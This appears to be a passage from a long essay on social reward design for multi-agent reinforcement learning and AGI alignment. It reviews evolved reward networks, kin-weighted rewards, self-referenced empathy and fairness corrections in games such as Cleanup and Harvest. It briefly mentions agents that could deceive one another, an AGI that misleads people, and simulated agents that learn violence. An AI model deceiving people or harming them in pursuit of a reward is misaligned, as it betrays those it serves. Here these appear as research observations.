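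The optimal reward doesn't have to resemble fitness. In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, an agent lives on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness is the number of steps on which it is not hungry. Drinking doesn't directly add to fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, and all those that beat the best reward based only on fitness penalised thirst. The best penalty was 0.04, and much larger or smaller ones did worse. An agent that already understood how thirst interferes with eating wouldn't need the penalty. The best reward therefore depends on how well the agent learns, as well as on what the designer wants.

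### A reward made of fourteen numbers

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, applied this approach to five-player Cleanup and Harvest. Each agent receives its extrinsic reward plus a social reward term u, which comes from a tiny neural network:

u = v₁ · max(0, w₁·f + b₁) + v₂ · max(0, w₂·f + b₂)

The input f is a list of five numbers, one for each player, with the agent's own number first. The network has two hidden units. Each takes a weighted sum of the five numbers, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The output weights v₁ and v₂ determine whether each unit adds to or subtracts from the agent's reward. Evolution sets all fourteen parameters: ten input weights, two constants and two output weights.

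Wang and colleagues tried two kinds of input. The retrospective version uses each player's reward trace, which shrinks by 2.5% per step, so an apple's contribution halves in about 27 steps. The prospective version uses each player's own estimate of its future extrinsic reward. Both versions assume that agents know these numbers exactly for every player.

Training combines fast learning with slow evolution:

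1. The program draws five agents from a population of 50 and has them play an episode. It runs 500 such episodes in parallel.
2. Each agent's policy network learns from the sum of the extrinsic and social rewards.
3. The program keeps a running average of extrinsic returns, meaning apples minus the cost of fines, and uses it as fitness. The social reward doesn't count, so a reward network can't score well just by paying out large rewards.
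4. Once the agents have had 4 million steps to learn, the program starts replacing unfit networks with copies of fitter ones. It occasionally moves a number in a copied reward network up or down by 0.1.

The copied policy networks keep everything the originals had learned. Animals don't inherit their parents' learned skills like this, but copying them saves a lot of computing time.

### Whose success counts

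The results depended on who played with whom and on whose returns counted as fitness. These are the results with retrospective inputs:

| Reward network | Choice of partners | Collective return |
|---|---|---|
| None | Random | About 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest |
| None | Cooperators together | No improvement |
| One per agent | Random | No improvement in Cleanup, moderate gain in Harvest |
| One per agent | Cooperators together | Very high |
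| One shared by all five | Random | About as high, and similar to hand-tuned inequity aversion |

A return of 400 in Harvest is what a group gets if everyone picks apples as fast as possible.

Evolutionary theory predicts the poor result for individual networks with random partners. Suppose a mutation makes one agent in Cleanup find it rewarding when others eat apples. That agent cleans the river while its four partners eat. Its return is now lower than theirs, so the program is likely to replace its reward network with a copy of a free rider's.

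Matching cooperators with each other protects generous agents from this. Wang and colleagues ranked agents by recent cooperativeness and grouped those with similar ranks. They measured cooperativeness in Cleanup by time spent cleaning, and in Harvest by how far an agent's return fell below the group's average, so a clumsy harvester would also look cooperative. Matching did not help agents without a reward network. It also requires a reliable signal of who is cooperative, which the experimenters computed for the agents but real partners may not provide.

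The shared network doesn't need such a signal. The reward networks form a separate population, and the program installs one of them in all five agents for each episode. Policies still compete on their individual returns, but a reward network's fitness is the group's total return. Because all five agents have the same reward network, none can gain by having a less generous one than the others, and a network that encourages free riding lowers its own fitness. Each reward network is also paired with different policies from one episode to the next, so it has to work with many of them.

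This procedure matched inequity aversion without anyone choosing the weights, which is impressive. But in the shared condition, all five agents have the same reward and selection uses the group's total, so comparing it with the individual condition doesn't show how much each of these two changes contributed.

Agents with a shared reward network did better than agents without one when the network's inputs were estimates of future reward, but their returns were lower and less stable than when the inputs were traces of past reward. Wang and colleagues think this is probably because the estimates are of little use until agents have learned to make good ones. This is a practical difficulty for Hughes and colleagues' suggestion that agents compare expected rewards.

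### Different games, different drives

Wang and colleagues then examined the shared retrospective networks, which had done best. In Cleanup, one of the two output weights had evolved to nearly zero, so the output depended almost entirely on one unit. They interpreted this to mean that it was enough for agents to find other agents' rewards rewarding, which is close to the prosocial formulas that programmers write by hand.

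In Harvest, both output weights were large and had opposite signs. Wang and colleagues suggest that agents perhaps needed a more complex reward to make sure that others didn't take too many apples. A made-up example shows how opposite signs could do this. Let s be a weighted sum of the players' recent rewards, and suppose that

u = max(0, s) − 3 · max(0, s − 10)

The social reward is 5 when s = 5 and peaks at 10 when s = 10. It falls to zero at s = 15 and to −10 at s = 20. This function rewards an agent when the group eats moderately and penalizes it when the group eats a lot.

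Opposite signs could also produce something more like envy or guilt. If one unit gave more weight to the agent's own trace and the other to its neighbours' traces, the network would compare the agent with its neighbours. The signs of the output weights therefore don't show which of these drives evolved. The input weights don't help much either, since Wang and colleagues describe them as positive but otherwise arbitrary. They attribute this to the random choice of partners, which created little selection pressure to treat one neighbour differently from another.

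Wang and colleagues see the difference between the games as an argument for evolving social rewards, because a designer can't anticipate the best weights for every environment. The difference is also a reason to worry about using an evolved reward in any other environment. Wang and colleagues evolved a separate network for each game and didn't report transferring one to the other. In Harvest, an agent with the Cleanup drive would receive social reward while its neighbours overharvested, at least until the apples ran out.

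### How much this says about human drives

The network's design limited which social rewards the search could find. Its only inputs were the players' past or expected rewards. It had no information about who had cleaned the river, who had fined whom, or what one agent thought of another, so gratitude and shame could not have evolved, however useful they might have been. The network could not represent even standard inequity aversion. With five players, the slope of that formula changes in four places, wherever the agent's reward equals another player's, but the slope of a network with two hidden units can change in only two.

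Wang and colleagues also imposed the group-level selection that made the shared network succeed. They acknowledge that their scheme isn't a standard case of multi-level selection, the theory that inspired it, because policies constantly switch between reward networks. One of the natural parallels they suggest is a cultural norm, which can spread independently of how well any one person does. If that is the best parallel, the evolved network is more like something people learn from their group than like an innate circuit in the hypothalamus.

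Kanagawa and Doya's *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025) came closer to natural conditions by leaving out the group criterion. Its simulated prey and predators burn energy, eat, reproduce and die. The young inherit their parent's reward weights, with mutations, but learn all their behaviour from scratch. Weights spread only if the animals carrying them leave more descendants. One weight sets how rewarding a prey animal finds it to see another prey nearby.

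In most of the five runs with standard settings, prey evolved a positive reward for seeing each other. In one run, the prey split into two lineages about halfway through. One stayed in groups, while the other was more solitary and turned away from predators more strongly. Both survived for millions of steps, and the solitary lineage eventually became larger. In runs with other settings, more capable predators made prey more sociable, and scarcer food made more of them solitary. When Kanagawa and Doya replaced the predators with stationary pits, the reward for seeing other agents became negative in every run they reported.

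Even the positive reward only makes an animal like being near others, since it depends on how close another animal is and not on how that animal is doing. The experiment also gives no reason to expect selection to produce friendliness by default. Human social instincts came from a particular evolutionary history, and a simulation with different predators or food could easily produce different instincts.

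### Concern for relatives

Kindness can evolve without selection between groups, because a gene can spread by making an animal help relatives that carry the same gene. According to Hamilton's rule, this happens when the benefit to the relative, multiplied by how closely the two are related, is greater than the loss to the helper.

Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, skipped the evolutionary search and wrote this principle into the reward:

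rᵢ* = rᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ h(gᵢ, gⱼ) · rⱼ

Each agent has a genotype g, which is a list of numbers, and h is the fraction of positions at which two genotypes match. For example, 1111 and 1110 match at three of four positions, so each agent weights the other's reward at 75%. The formula is like the toy formula for Cleanup, except that it sums the others' rewards instead of averaging them and has a separate weight for each pair of agents.

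In a Prisoner's Dilemma where cooperating costs an agent c and gives its partner b, cooperation changes the agent's inclusive reward by hb − c. The agent should therefore cooperate when h is greater than c/b, which is Hamilton's rule. Rosseau and colleagues tested this with 64 agents, one for each possible genotype of six two-valued genes. The agents could recognise each partner but couldn't see its genes, and they learned separately how to act towards each one. They learned to cooperate with partners whose genetic similarity to them was above the predicted threshold and to defect against the rest. Without the inclusive reward, they all defected.

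In another experiment, agents couldn't tell their opponents apart, so they had to treat everyone alike. They cooperated more when most of their contacts belonged to their own genetic community. Both results show that simple learners can maximise the formula, but cooperation in these games is a single move. Rosseau and colleagues leave games that extend over space and time to future work.

In *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek had already tried a related reward in a survival game. At each step, an agent's reward is its total genetic similarity to all living agents, itself included. Its final reward also depends on how many copies of its genes survive after its death. The agents can gather food, reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take half its food.

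In the version with five separate families, the same reward produced both violence between families and self-sacrifice within them. The agents first learned to attack everyone they met, and as the families grew, relatives killed one another too. The agents then began to use the kinship information in their observations to spare relatives and attack others, and average lifespan peaked. Later, old infertile agents let younger relatives kill and eat them, which passed their food on to the next generation.

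An AGI would not be related to any human, so h would be 0 for every person and the inclusive reward would make it indifferent to people. Rosseau and colleagues expect indifference between agents that share no genes even when resources are plentiful. When resources are scarce, they expect agents to favour close relatives over distant ones, and distant types may attack each other. Copies of the AGI would be perfect relatives, so each would value the others' rewards as much as its own. Kin-weighted concern could therefore unite a population of AGIs without giving any of them a reason to care about humans.

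A programmer could get around this by giving the AGI a made-up genotype that matches everyone's. But the programmer would then be picking the weight h by hand, and could no longer use biology as a guide to its value.

The formula also leaves out a valuable feature of human drives. People can love an adopted child or grieve for a friend because the drives that evolution gave us don't require genetic relatedness. Neither does Byrnes's proposed Sympathy Reward. In Singh and colleagues' terms, human kindness comes from a reward that differs from fitness. Putting genetic fitness directly into an AGI's reward would remove that difference, which is the part of human drives most worth copying.

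### Choosing the criterion and the games

Search can still help when someone has a formula and a good way to score the results. For instance, it could set the strength of a guilt term together with the decay of its reward trace. But it will tune a reward to whatever criterion the designer supplies.

Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang (2021), in *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution*, showed this with the video game Pong. They divided the screen into three zones and let the reward be 0 or 1 in each, depending on where the ball was. That gave eight possible reward signals. They then ran the same search with three different goals:

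| Goal | Ball past the opponent | Ball between the paddles | Ball past the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win points | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep the rally going | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lose points | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the search selected for losing at Pong, the signal that survived gives no reward. An agent without any reward learns nothing, so it loses. Agents trained on several other signals did about as badly, and the algorithm broke ties at random. The search met its criterion without producing any drive to lose. Similarly, a social reward could score well in a game where the agents do no harm simply because they haven't learned how.

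Wang and colleagues' criterion, collective return, ignores inequality. Even when groups did well, rewards were less equal in Cleanup than in Harvest. A designer who wanted to protect the agents that do the cleaning could instead select on Nash welfare, a geometric mean of the agents' returns that falls towards zero if any agent ends up with nothing. The designer would have to make that moral decision, because it can't come from the search.

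For an AGI, the criterion would have to measure how well things go for people, including people who can't complain or whom the AGI has misled. Anyone who could write such a criterion would already have solved much of the problem that social instincts are meant to help with. The designer would also have to choose the worlds in which the search takes place, and agents can evolve drives that depend on accidental features of those worlds. In Kanagawa and Doya's simulation with pits, an agent lost 10 units of energy when it fell into a pit, and many agents died near the pits. Yet in all five reported runs, the agents evolved a positive reward for seeing pits, probably because food tended to collect around them.

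## Where the agent gets its information about others' welfare

A social reward depends on how well the other agents are doing, whether a programmer writes the formula or an evolutionary search finds it. In most of the game experiments, that information came directly from the simulator. Hughes and colleagues let their agents "observe the smoothed reward of every player on each timestep", and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed "perfect knowledge of other agents' rewards". This is privileged access, meaning access to information that an agent could not get by observing the world.

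Wang and colleagues made the assumption on purpose, so that errors in the signal would not obscure the effects of evolution. As a next step, they suggest a noisier signal, more like a smile or a frown, and perhaps agents that can deceive each other. Hughes and colleagues objected to group rewards partly because a realistic agent may not have access to them, but their own method also relies on information that such an agent may not have.

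An AGI will not receive anyone's reward signal. If Byrnes is right, the human brain computes rewards, but other people can't read them. Even if they could, those rewards would be a poor guide to welfare, because a cigarette is rewarding to a smoker who wants to quit.

A brain-like AGI would probably keep learning from reward while it worked, as people do, so it would need numbers for others' welfare even after training. A finished policy doesn't, because it can run without its reward function. Getting the numbers is a problem during training too, since there are none for real people and programmers choose the ones for simulated people.

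The usual formulas also start from reward numbers, which leaves out most of the work of measuring and comparing welfare. In Cleanup, an apple is worth 1 to every agent, the reward arrives as the agent eats, and no agent can fake it. An AGI watching a person would have to infer how the person feels from their face, a few words and the situation. The person might be hiding the feeling, or might not feel the effects of an event until years later. The AGI would also need a way to compare one person's headache with another's boredom. Some researchers avoid the problem by rewarding agents for influencing what others do, but influence doesn't measure how anyone is faring.

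### Estimating others' rewards from one's own

In October 2026, Mohamed and colleagues tried removing agents' access to one another's rewards. They start from a distinction in psychology between cognitive empathy, which is working out how someone is doing, and motivational empathy, which is caring about it. A standard social reward models only motivational empathy. Their agents add cognitive empathy through self-reference, in which each agent estimates what it would have earned in another's place.

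During training, the method works as follows:

1. Agent i receives every agent's transitions, meaning what each agent observed, what it did and what it observed next. It receives no rewards except its own.
2. It trains a small neural network, fᵢ, to predict its own reward from its own transitions.
3. It applies the same network to the transitions of another agent, j, which gives the estimate r̂ᵢⱼ = fᵢ(oⱼ, aⱼ, oⱼ′).
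4. It adds up the estimates in a reward trace for each agent and feeds the traces into an ordinary social reward formula.

Suppose agent 1 has often moved onto an apple and received +1. Its network comes to output about 1 for that kind of transition. The network also outputs about 1 when the record shows agent 2 moving onto an apple, and about 0 when it shows agent 3 cleaning the river, though agent 1 never sees the other agents' rewards.

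An agent can only estimate rewards that it has received itself, and it can forget them. An agent that settles into cleaning stops eating apples, so its recent experience soon contains none. Mohamed and colleagues therefore store up to 2,048 of each agent's own transitions that brought a reward or a penalty, and keep training its reward-prediction network on them. They train this network only to predict the agent's real rewards, so the agent can't ease its guilt by learning to overestimate how well its neighbours are doing.

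They tried three familiar social terms: inequity aversion, the weighted-sum form of SVO, and benevolence, a prosocial reward based on the others' average trace. They also tried using the estimates at two points in the learning process.

In the reward version, agent i learns from its extrinsic reward plus the social term, as in earlier work. In the update version, its reward stays purely selfish. This type of learner scores an action by how much better or worse things then went than it expected, and becomes more likely to repeat the action if the score is positive and less likely if it is negative. The update version calculates a similar score for every other agent, using agent i's own reward network and expectations, and mixes those scores into agent i's own. If the others' prospects improve after agent i cleans the river, agent i becomes more likely to clean.

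Mohamed and colleagues point out that the update version has no fixed social objective. Its agents develop a habit of helping, but their rewards and their predictions of future reward include only their own apples and fines. An AGI that used such predictions to plan would probably find no reason in them to help anyone. A programmer also couldn't put the update version into a reward function, because it changes the learning algorithm itself. The reward version is therefore the closer model of a social instinct.

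### Counting what an agent is about to earn

To stop reward traces from making a busy cleaner look poor, Mohamed and colleagues tested an optional look-ahead. It adds expected future reward, replacing the trace eᵢⱼ with

xᵢⱼ = eᵢⱼ + w · γ · Vᵢ(oⱼ′)

Here Vᵢ is agent i's own prediction of future return from a given observation, and w = (1 − γ)/(1 − γλ) puts past and future on the same scale. With γ = 0.99 and a trace that shrinks by 4% per step, w is 0.25.

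For example, an eater might have a trace of 2.5 and expect a further 4, while a cleaner has a trace of 0 and expects 12. The eater is 2.5 ahead on traces alone. With the look-ahead, they score about 3.5 and 3, so the gap falls to 0.5 and a guilty eater has much less reason to stop eating. The gap shrinks only because the cleaner has better prospects, and it would stay at 2.5 if their prospects were the same.

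The look-ahead is also a form of projection, because Vᵢ estimates what agent i would go on to earn from agent j's position if agent i behaved as it usually does. Agent j may behave differently.

### Results in three games

Mohamed and colleagues used Cleanup with five players, Harvest with seven, and Escape Room. In the five-player Escape Room, each agent chooses at every step whether to stay put, pull a lever or go to the door. Pulling the lever takes 1 from the agent's reward. If at least three agents pull it in the same step, the door opens and every agent at the door gets 10. The best possible total is 17, because two agents can escape while three pull the lever. Selfish agents never learn to pull it, since doing so benefits only others.

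In the main experiments, every agent could see the whole map. The researchers tuned each type of agent on three random seeds, froze the settings, and trained it again from scratch on eight new seeds. These are the average results for Cleanup on the held-out seeds:

| Agents | Collective return | Poorest agent | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 248 | 5 | 37 |
| Benevolent, true rewards | 1,530 | 0 | 70 |
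| Benevolent, estimates in the reward | 1,512 | 0 | 85 |
| Benevolent, estimates in the update | 1,286 | 83 | 214 |
| Inequity-averse, true rewards | 964 | 96 | 178 |
| Inequity-averse, estimates in the update | 590 | 40 | 102 |
| Inequity-averse, estimates in the reward, with look-ahead | 1,353 | 251 | 270 |

The clearest comparison is between benevolent agents with true rewards and benevolent agents with estimates in the reward, because both use the same formula. Their totals and levels of unfairness were almost identical. In the groups with true rewards, the richest agent ate a third of the apples and cleaned almost nothing, while the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. Better information can't fix this unfairness because the formula doesn't include inequality.

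Self-referenced inequity aversion with the look-ahead gave a total about 12% lower than the highest one, but the agents shared it almost evenly. Each ate about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning. The poorest agent received 251, compared with 271 for an equal share. The 12% difference may only reflect variation between seeds, because the 95% intervals overlap (1,530 ± 289 for the highest total and 1,353 ± 93 for this one).

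Oddly, these agents also did better than inequity-averse agents that knew the true rewards. The look-ahead probably explains much of the difference, because the agents with true rewards didn't have it, and without it the self-referenced agents' total was only about half as large. Results for other group sizes are mixed. With seven agents, self-referenced inequity aversion gave a higher total even without the look-ahead (1,069 to 345), but with three agents the true rewards gave the higher total. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that true rewards exaggerate the gaps between agents, though they did not test this directly.

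In Escape Room, self-referenced inequity aversion with the look-ahead reached the maximum of 17 on every seed, and benevolence in the update version averaged 15.7. An agent that has gone through the open door has learned that doing so is worth 10, so it can recognise the benefit when another agent does the same. Without the look-ahead, benevolence in the reward version had no effect, because agents that don't pull the lever never reach an open door. Their networks therefore have no reward to learn from, and the social term stays at zero.

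In every successful group in Escape Room, the same three agents pulled the lever in every episode, at a loss to themselves. Mohamed and colleagues then gave each agent a record of everyone's estimated returns over many episodes, and reduced the gains of agents that had been ahead. The agents began to share the work of pulling the lever, but their total return fell to about three quarters of the maximum. They had no way to agree on whose turn it was, and the right number of agents pulled the lever about as often as would be expected by chance.

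Harvest gave the weakest results. Collective return was 211 for selfish agents, 657 for benevolent agents with true rewards, and 416 for benevolent agents in the update version. In the true-reward groups, one agent got nearly all the extra apples. The self-referenced agents spread their harvest over much more of the episode than selfish agents did, but their poorest member received only 8.5, compared with 28 in the selfish groups. In the reward version, benevolent agents averaged −1,604, and results varied enormously between seeds. Only fines can push a total below zero. The network for estimating rewards was also cruder in this game, and the 50-point fine dominated what it learned.

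The update version is also weak in large groups. It averages over the other agents, so an action's effect on any one of them counts for less as the group grows. In Escape Room with twelve agents, those using the update version of benevolence earned nothing. This trend is discouraging for a machine whose actions might affect millions of people.

### A smaller view and different tastes

Mohamed and colleagues then limited each agent's view to a 15 × 15 window. The update version of benevolence still worked in Cleanup, where agents earned a total of about 1,280 without memory and 1,725 with it. Agents using inequity aversion with the look-ahead, which had been the fairest method with a full view, earned nothing without memory and only about 400 with it.

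The reward estimates were too accurate to be the cause. Their correlation with the true rewards stayed between 0.98 and 0.99, which makes sense because an agent eats at the centre of its own window. Two further runs point to the look-ahead instead. When the researchers removed it from the self-referenced agents and kept the same weights, the total rose from zero to 111. Agents with true rewards totalled 573 without the look-ahead and zero with it. A small window on another part of the map can look unlike anything the agent has learned to value. The agent then misjudges its neighbour's prospects and reacts to a gap that doesn't exist.

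So it was easy to recognise that another agent had just eaten, but much harder to judge what would happen to it next. Assessing a person's welfare often requires the second kind of judgement. For example, a job offer matters mainly because of the years that follow it.

In another Cleanup experiment, two of the five agents received a reward of 2 for each apple, while the others received 1. Self-reference then misjudges others' rewards, since an agent that gets 1 per apple will underestimate the reward of a neighbour that gets 2. The self-referenced groups still shared more evenly than the groups with true rewards. Under inequity aversion, the poorest agent received 224 with self-reference and 117 with true rewards. Under benevolence, it received 101 with self-reference and 1 with true rewards.

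This test was too easy to show whether projection does harm. Agents that valued apples more ate about as many as the others, even in groups that knew the true rewards. The agents weren't using the information that self-reference gets wrong, so the errors made little difference. Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that a real test would need a social term that responds to differences in how agents value apples when agents can see those differences. The agents also differed only in how much they valued apples, and none disliked them.

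### The information that the agents still get

Even without access to one another's rewards, the agents still receive a record during training of what every other agent saw and did, including views of places they could not see themselves. Each agent's social reward depends on these records, although once trained it acts on its own observations alone. An AGI has no such access to what a person sees and can only watch the person from outside, even during training.

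The simulator also centres each observation on the agent it belongs to. Eating an apple therefore looks the same in every agent's observations, so a network trained on one agent's meals can recognise another's. If agent 1 had only its own view, agent 2's meal would appear as a small change near the edge of the picture, unlike anything agent 1 sees when it eats.

Finally, every agent gains reward from apples and loses it from fines, and the record shows each of these events. Mohamed and colleagues say that their method can't handle agents that get their rewards from different events, or from events that the record doesn't show. A person's toothache poses both problems for an AGI, which doesn't get toothaches and can't see the person's pain.

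The records also come sorted by agent, so no agent has to work out which things in its world have experiences, or which agent each experience belongs to.

### The symbol grounding problem

If Byrnes is right about the brain, evolution had to make social instincts work without any of these privileges. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, another post in his introductory series, he imagines an acquaintance, Rita, saying something about politics that implies she thinks he is stupid. This should set off an innate reaction in his hypothalamus or brainstem. But his ideas of Rita, politics and insults are unlabeled patterns of activity in the cortex that he learned during his lifetime.

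The genome can't connect those neurons to the innate circuit, because nothing determines before birth which neurons will come to stand for Rita. Saying that the brain learns the connection isn't enough either, because a learning algorithm needs a signal that shows when its answers are right, and some part of the brain would have to compute that signal. This is the symbol grounding problem. Byrnes concedes that one could respond by rejecting his picture of the brain, though he thinks there is a solution. The May 2026 version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* still presents the problem as the main obstacle to explaining how these instincts work.

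Byrnes's proposed solution resembles self-reference. Over a lifetime, part of the brain learns to predict when to cringe, and the pattern for "my stomach is getting punched" becomes a strong predictor. The pattern for "his stomach is getting punched" partly overlaps with it, so seeing someone else get punched sends a weaker cringe signal to the brainstem. Byrnes calls this a *transient empathetic simulation*. It is quick and involuntary, and it gives an innate circuit a usable sign of what another person feels.

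The same signal can lead to spite as well as compassion, depending on the person's mood and how much they like the other person. Self-reference is similarly neutral, since Mohamed and colleagues use the same estimates for both benevolence and envy.

In a footnote, Byrnes describes two difficulties with his proposal. First, a brief cringe might come from imagining a punch to one's own stomach, so the brainstem needs a way to tell whose feeling it is. He suspects that the brain has a separate detector for when someone is paying attention to another person. Second, one would expect the response to fade with experience. Each time a person sees someone else take a punch and nothing happens to them, ordinary learning should correct their brain's response so that they stop cringing. To prevent this, the brain would have to withhold that correction in exactly those cases.

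Self-referenced agents avoid both difficulties. The simulator records each transition under the right agent, so an agent can't confuse a neighbour's reward with its own. Each network also trains only on its own agent's transitions, so watching others eat while receiving nothing never teaches it that apples are worthless. This takes a few lines of code, whereas Byrnes has to propose extra brain circuits to solve the same problems.

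The brain also has to connect seeing someone else get punched with feeling a punch, although the two experiences have little in common. Byrnes relies on overlap between learned concepts for this. The game agents don't need this connection because they receive each event from the point of view of the agent it happened to.

### Three ingredients for an AGI

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes considers how to build Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward into an AGI. He lists three ingredients:

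1. The AGI has concepts of human emotions, with labels that code outside its learned model can read.
2. It actually uses those concepts when it notices or thinks about people.
3. Those thoughts trigger a social reward.

Labelling the AGI's learned concepts is a serious obstacle. An AGI that learns about the world will presumably form some concept of sadness, but a reward function can't use that concept unless something shows where to find it. Programmers could look for it with interpretability tools, which are methods for working out what the activity inside a neural network represents. Byrnes leans towards this approach and doubts that programmers could build in a ready-made list of emotions instead. The AGI would still have to learn how each emotion relates to faces, voices and situations, which is the hard part.

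Either approach would be easier with a detailed model of how human emotions and moods work, but Byrnes says nobody has one. An AGI's concepts will also change as it learns, so if the labels stay fixed, they may end up attached to the wrong patterns. But if the labels keep updating, errors in the signal that updates them will affect what the AGI wants.

To get the AGI to apply these concepts to people, Byrnes suggests using detectors for human faces, speech and so on, which ordinary machine learning can already supply. Things other than people might also set off the detectors, which is a separate problem. Once the labels and detectors work, the trigger could be fairly ordinary code. Of these parts, social dilemma research has studied the trigger most.

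The self-referenced agents have very simple versions of the first two ingredients. Each agent can attribute only one feeling, a number that its own network produces in a form the social formula can use. The simulator labels the records that belong to other agents, and the training code applies the network to each of those records at every step. An agent therefore always attributes a feeling to its neighbours, whereas an AGI could have a good concept of sadness and rarely apply it to the people around it.

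The experiment narrows the gap slightly by showing that social rewards can work with learned estimates as well as with exact numbers, and that agents using such estimates can share work fairly. It also revealed practical problems that AGI designers might face, such as agents forgetting rewards they no longer receive and misjudging others' prospects from unfamiliar viewpoints. But it gives no evidence about whether an AGI could identify another being's feelings among unlabelled concepts, because no agent had to. An experiment in which agents saw their neighbours only from outside would come closer to testing this.

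### Projecting an AGI's needs onto people

Self-reference works best between agents with the same needs. An AGI's needs would probably be very different from ours, and it would have no experience of some human needs. An AGI that has never been hungry has no examples of hunger to learn from, so its reward network would have to estimate the effect of a missed meal without any data. If that estimate is zero, a benevolent AGI gets no social reward for feeding anyone. The agents in Escape Room also have no examples to learn from until one of them has been through the door.

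Other needs might be reversed. If programmers rewarded an AGI for keeping its processors cool, it would judge by self-reference that a person in a freezing room was doing well. Learning more about people wouldn't necessarily help. The AGI could know that the person was shivering and wanted a blanket, and still receive a social reward for the cold, because its reward function would use the projection of its own needs rather than this knowledge.

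Even a desirable drive could cause trouble if an AGI assumes that people share it. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes suggests giving an AGI an innate dislike of confusion, in the hope that it will come to take pride in honesty and in sharing what it understands. If the AGI assumed that people dislike confusion as it does, it might think it kind to correct every mistake, even one made by a grieving person at a funeral.

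People make similar errors. Mohamed and colleagues cite psychological research in which people assumed that others shared their preferences, and adjusted too little from their own point of view. But people have similar bodies, so someone who guesses from their own case will usually be roughly right about another person's hunger or pain, whereas an AGI couldn't count on its own case being a good guide.

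Programmers could try to give the AGI more human feelings, but they might have to include some that nobody wants it to have. Byrnes would prefer to leave out spite, but he worries that an AGI without a major human emotion may not be able to simulate it in others. He considers making spite very weak, including it only during training, or finding a workaround that doesn't imitate the brain.

Mohamed and colleagues suggest that an agent could use its own reward model as a first guess about others' rewards and correct it by watching what they do. This would combine self-reference with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's rewards from its behaviour. For example, seeing a person turn up the heating would give the AGI evidence that people don't like freezing rooms. But inverse reinforcement learning has to assume something about how people's choices reflect what they want, which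 is difficult in cases like a smoker who keeps failing to quit. The less an AGI's needs resemble ours, the more it would have to correct its first guess. For an AGI with no human needs, that guess would be almost useless, and its social rewards would depend entirely on what it had learned about people.

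## What changes with varied payoffs, unequal power and stronger learners

Even perfect information about everyone's rewards wouldn't tell an AGI which people are better off. In most of the games, that information is enough only because the programmers made an apple worth 1 to every agent. They also gave the players equal power over one another and used learners that are bad at looking ahead. An AGI living among people couldn't count on any of these conditions.

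### Equal totals and unequal lives

Suppose an AGI has 14 meals a week to divide between two people, Ada and Ben. Its reward function counts each meal as 1 for whoever receives it, and penalises any gap between their totals. Ada has no other food, while Ben already has all he can eat. If each gets seven meals, there is no penalty, but Ada eats only once a day and Ben throws his seven away. Giving Ada all 14 would leave both of them well fed, but the gap would reduce the AGI's reward. A prosocial formula that adds up the meals would give the same reward for every split, because the total is always 14.

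The programmer could replace the meal count with a better measure of welfare, but if that measure is still a single number, someone has to decide how many meals offset a day of pain from a toothache. An AGI with that reward could then leave Ben's toothache untreated and make up for it by giving him enough extra meals.

Even in Cleanup, the group's total reward can hide problems, because too few cleaners can produce the same total as too many. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, language models write strategies for ten agents and revise them after each test. The final strategies from one of the models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, earned the group 1.79 per step when it received only the average reward, and 2.75 when it also received other measures, including equality and how late in the episode agents were still eating. Very unequal rewards indicated too many cleaners, and a harvest that ended early indicated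 too few.

Comparing rewards between people is also difficult. If every reward in Ben's reward function doubled, he would behave exactly as before, because the same choices would still be best. But his total would double, and a formula that compares totals would treat him as better off. An AGI that infers people's rewards only from their choices therefore can't tell whose gains matter more, which it needs to know before it can add their rewards together or measure the gap between them.

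### When the same apple pays some agents more

*Fairness over Equality*, a paper from February 2026, shows how social rewards go wrong when agents differ. It uses a Harvest game with ten agents, in which a hit from a beam removes the target for 25 steps, and Coins, a game for a red agent and a blue one. In Coins, each agent gets 1 for any coin it picks up, but its partner loses 2 if the coin is the partner's colour. Two agents that grab every coin average about zero, because half of the coins they take are their partner's colour.

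They made four unequal versions:

| Game | How the agents differ |
|---|---|
| Coins, unequal rewards | One agent gets 0.5 per coin and loses 1 if its partner takes a coin of its colour. The other gets 1.5 and loses 3. |
| Harvest, unequal rewards | Five agents get 0.5 per apple and five get 1.5. |
| Coins, unequal effects | After one of the agents takes its partner's coin, only coins of its own colour appear for 25 steps. |
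| Harvest, unequal effects | Five agents have a beam with a larger radius. |

The researchers forced some agents to cooperate and confirmed that defecting still gave a higher payoff for every type of agent. They then compared selfish agents with agents that had either inequity aversion or an SVO target of 45°.

In Harvest with unequal rewards, inequity aversion made the low-reward agents stop moving, and the high-reward agents collected the remaining apples. As a rough illustration of the penalty's size, if every agent has just eaten ten apples, the low-reward agents have traces of 5 and the high-reward agents 15. With the envy weight of 3 that the researchers used, each low-reward agent loses about 17 per step for being behind. Eating another apple would earn it only 0.5 and hardly narrow the gap.

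SVO made the low-reward agents violent. Both types fired equally often, but the high-reward agents spent more time out of play, so the low-reward agents must have been aiming at them. Shooting was an effective way to close the gap because an agent's reward trace in these experiments shrinks by about 11% per step, so an agent that can't eat for 25 steps loses about 94% of it.

Both formulas use a higher reward as a sign of greed. That is a reasonable guess in ordinary Harvest, but here the rewards of two equally restrained agents can differ by a factor of three.

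The researchers' main correction is to judge each agent against its own range. They replace its trace e with

ê = (e − e_min) / (e_max − e_min)

where e_min and e_max are the lowest and highest values that the agent's trace has reached so far. They illustrate the idea with two prisoners, one of whom has an earlier conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If that prisoner testifies and the other stays silent, the one who testified serves five years and the one who was betrayed serves three. Judged by years in prison, the betrayer looks like the victim. On the corrected scale, the betrayer scores 1 and the victim scores 0, and if both stay silent, both score 0.67.

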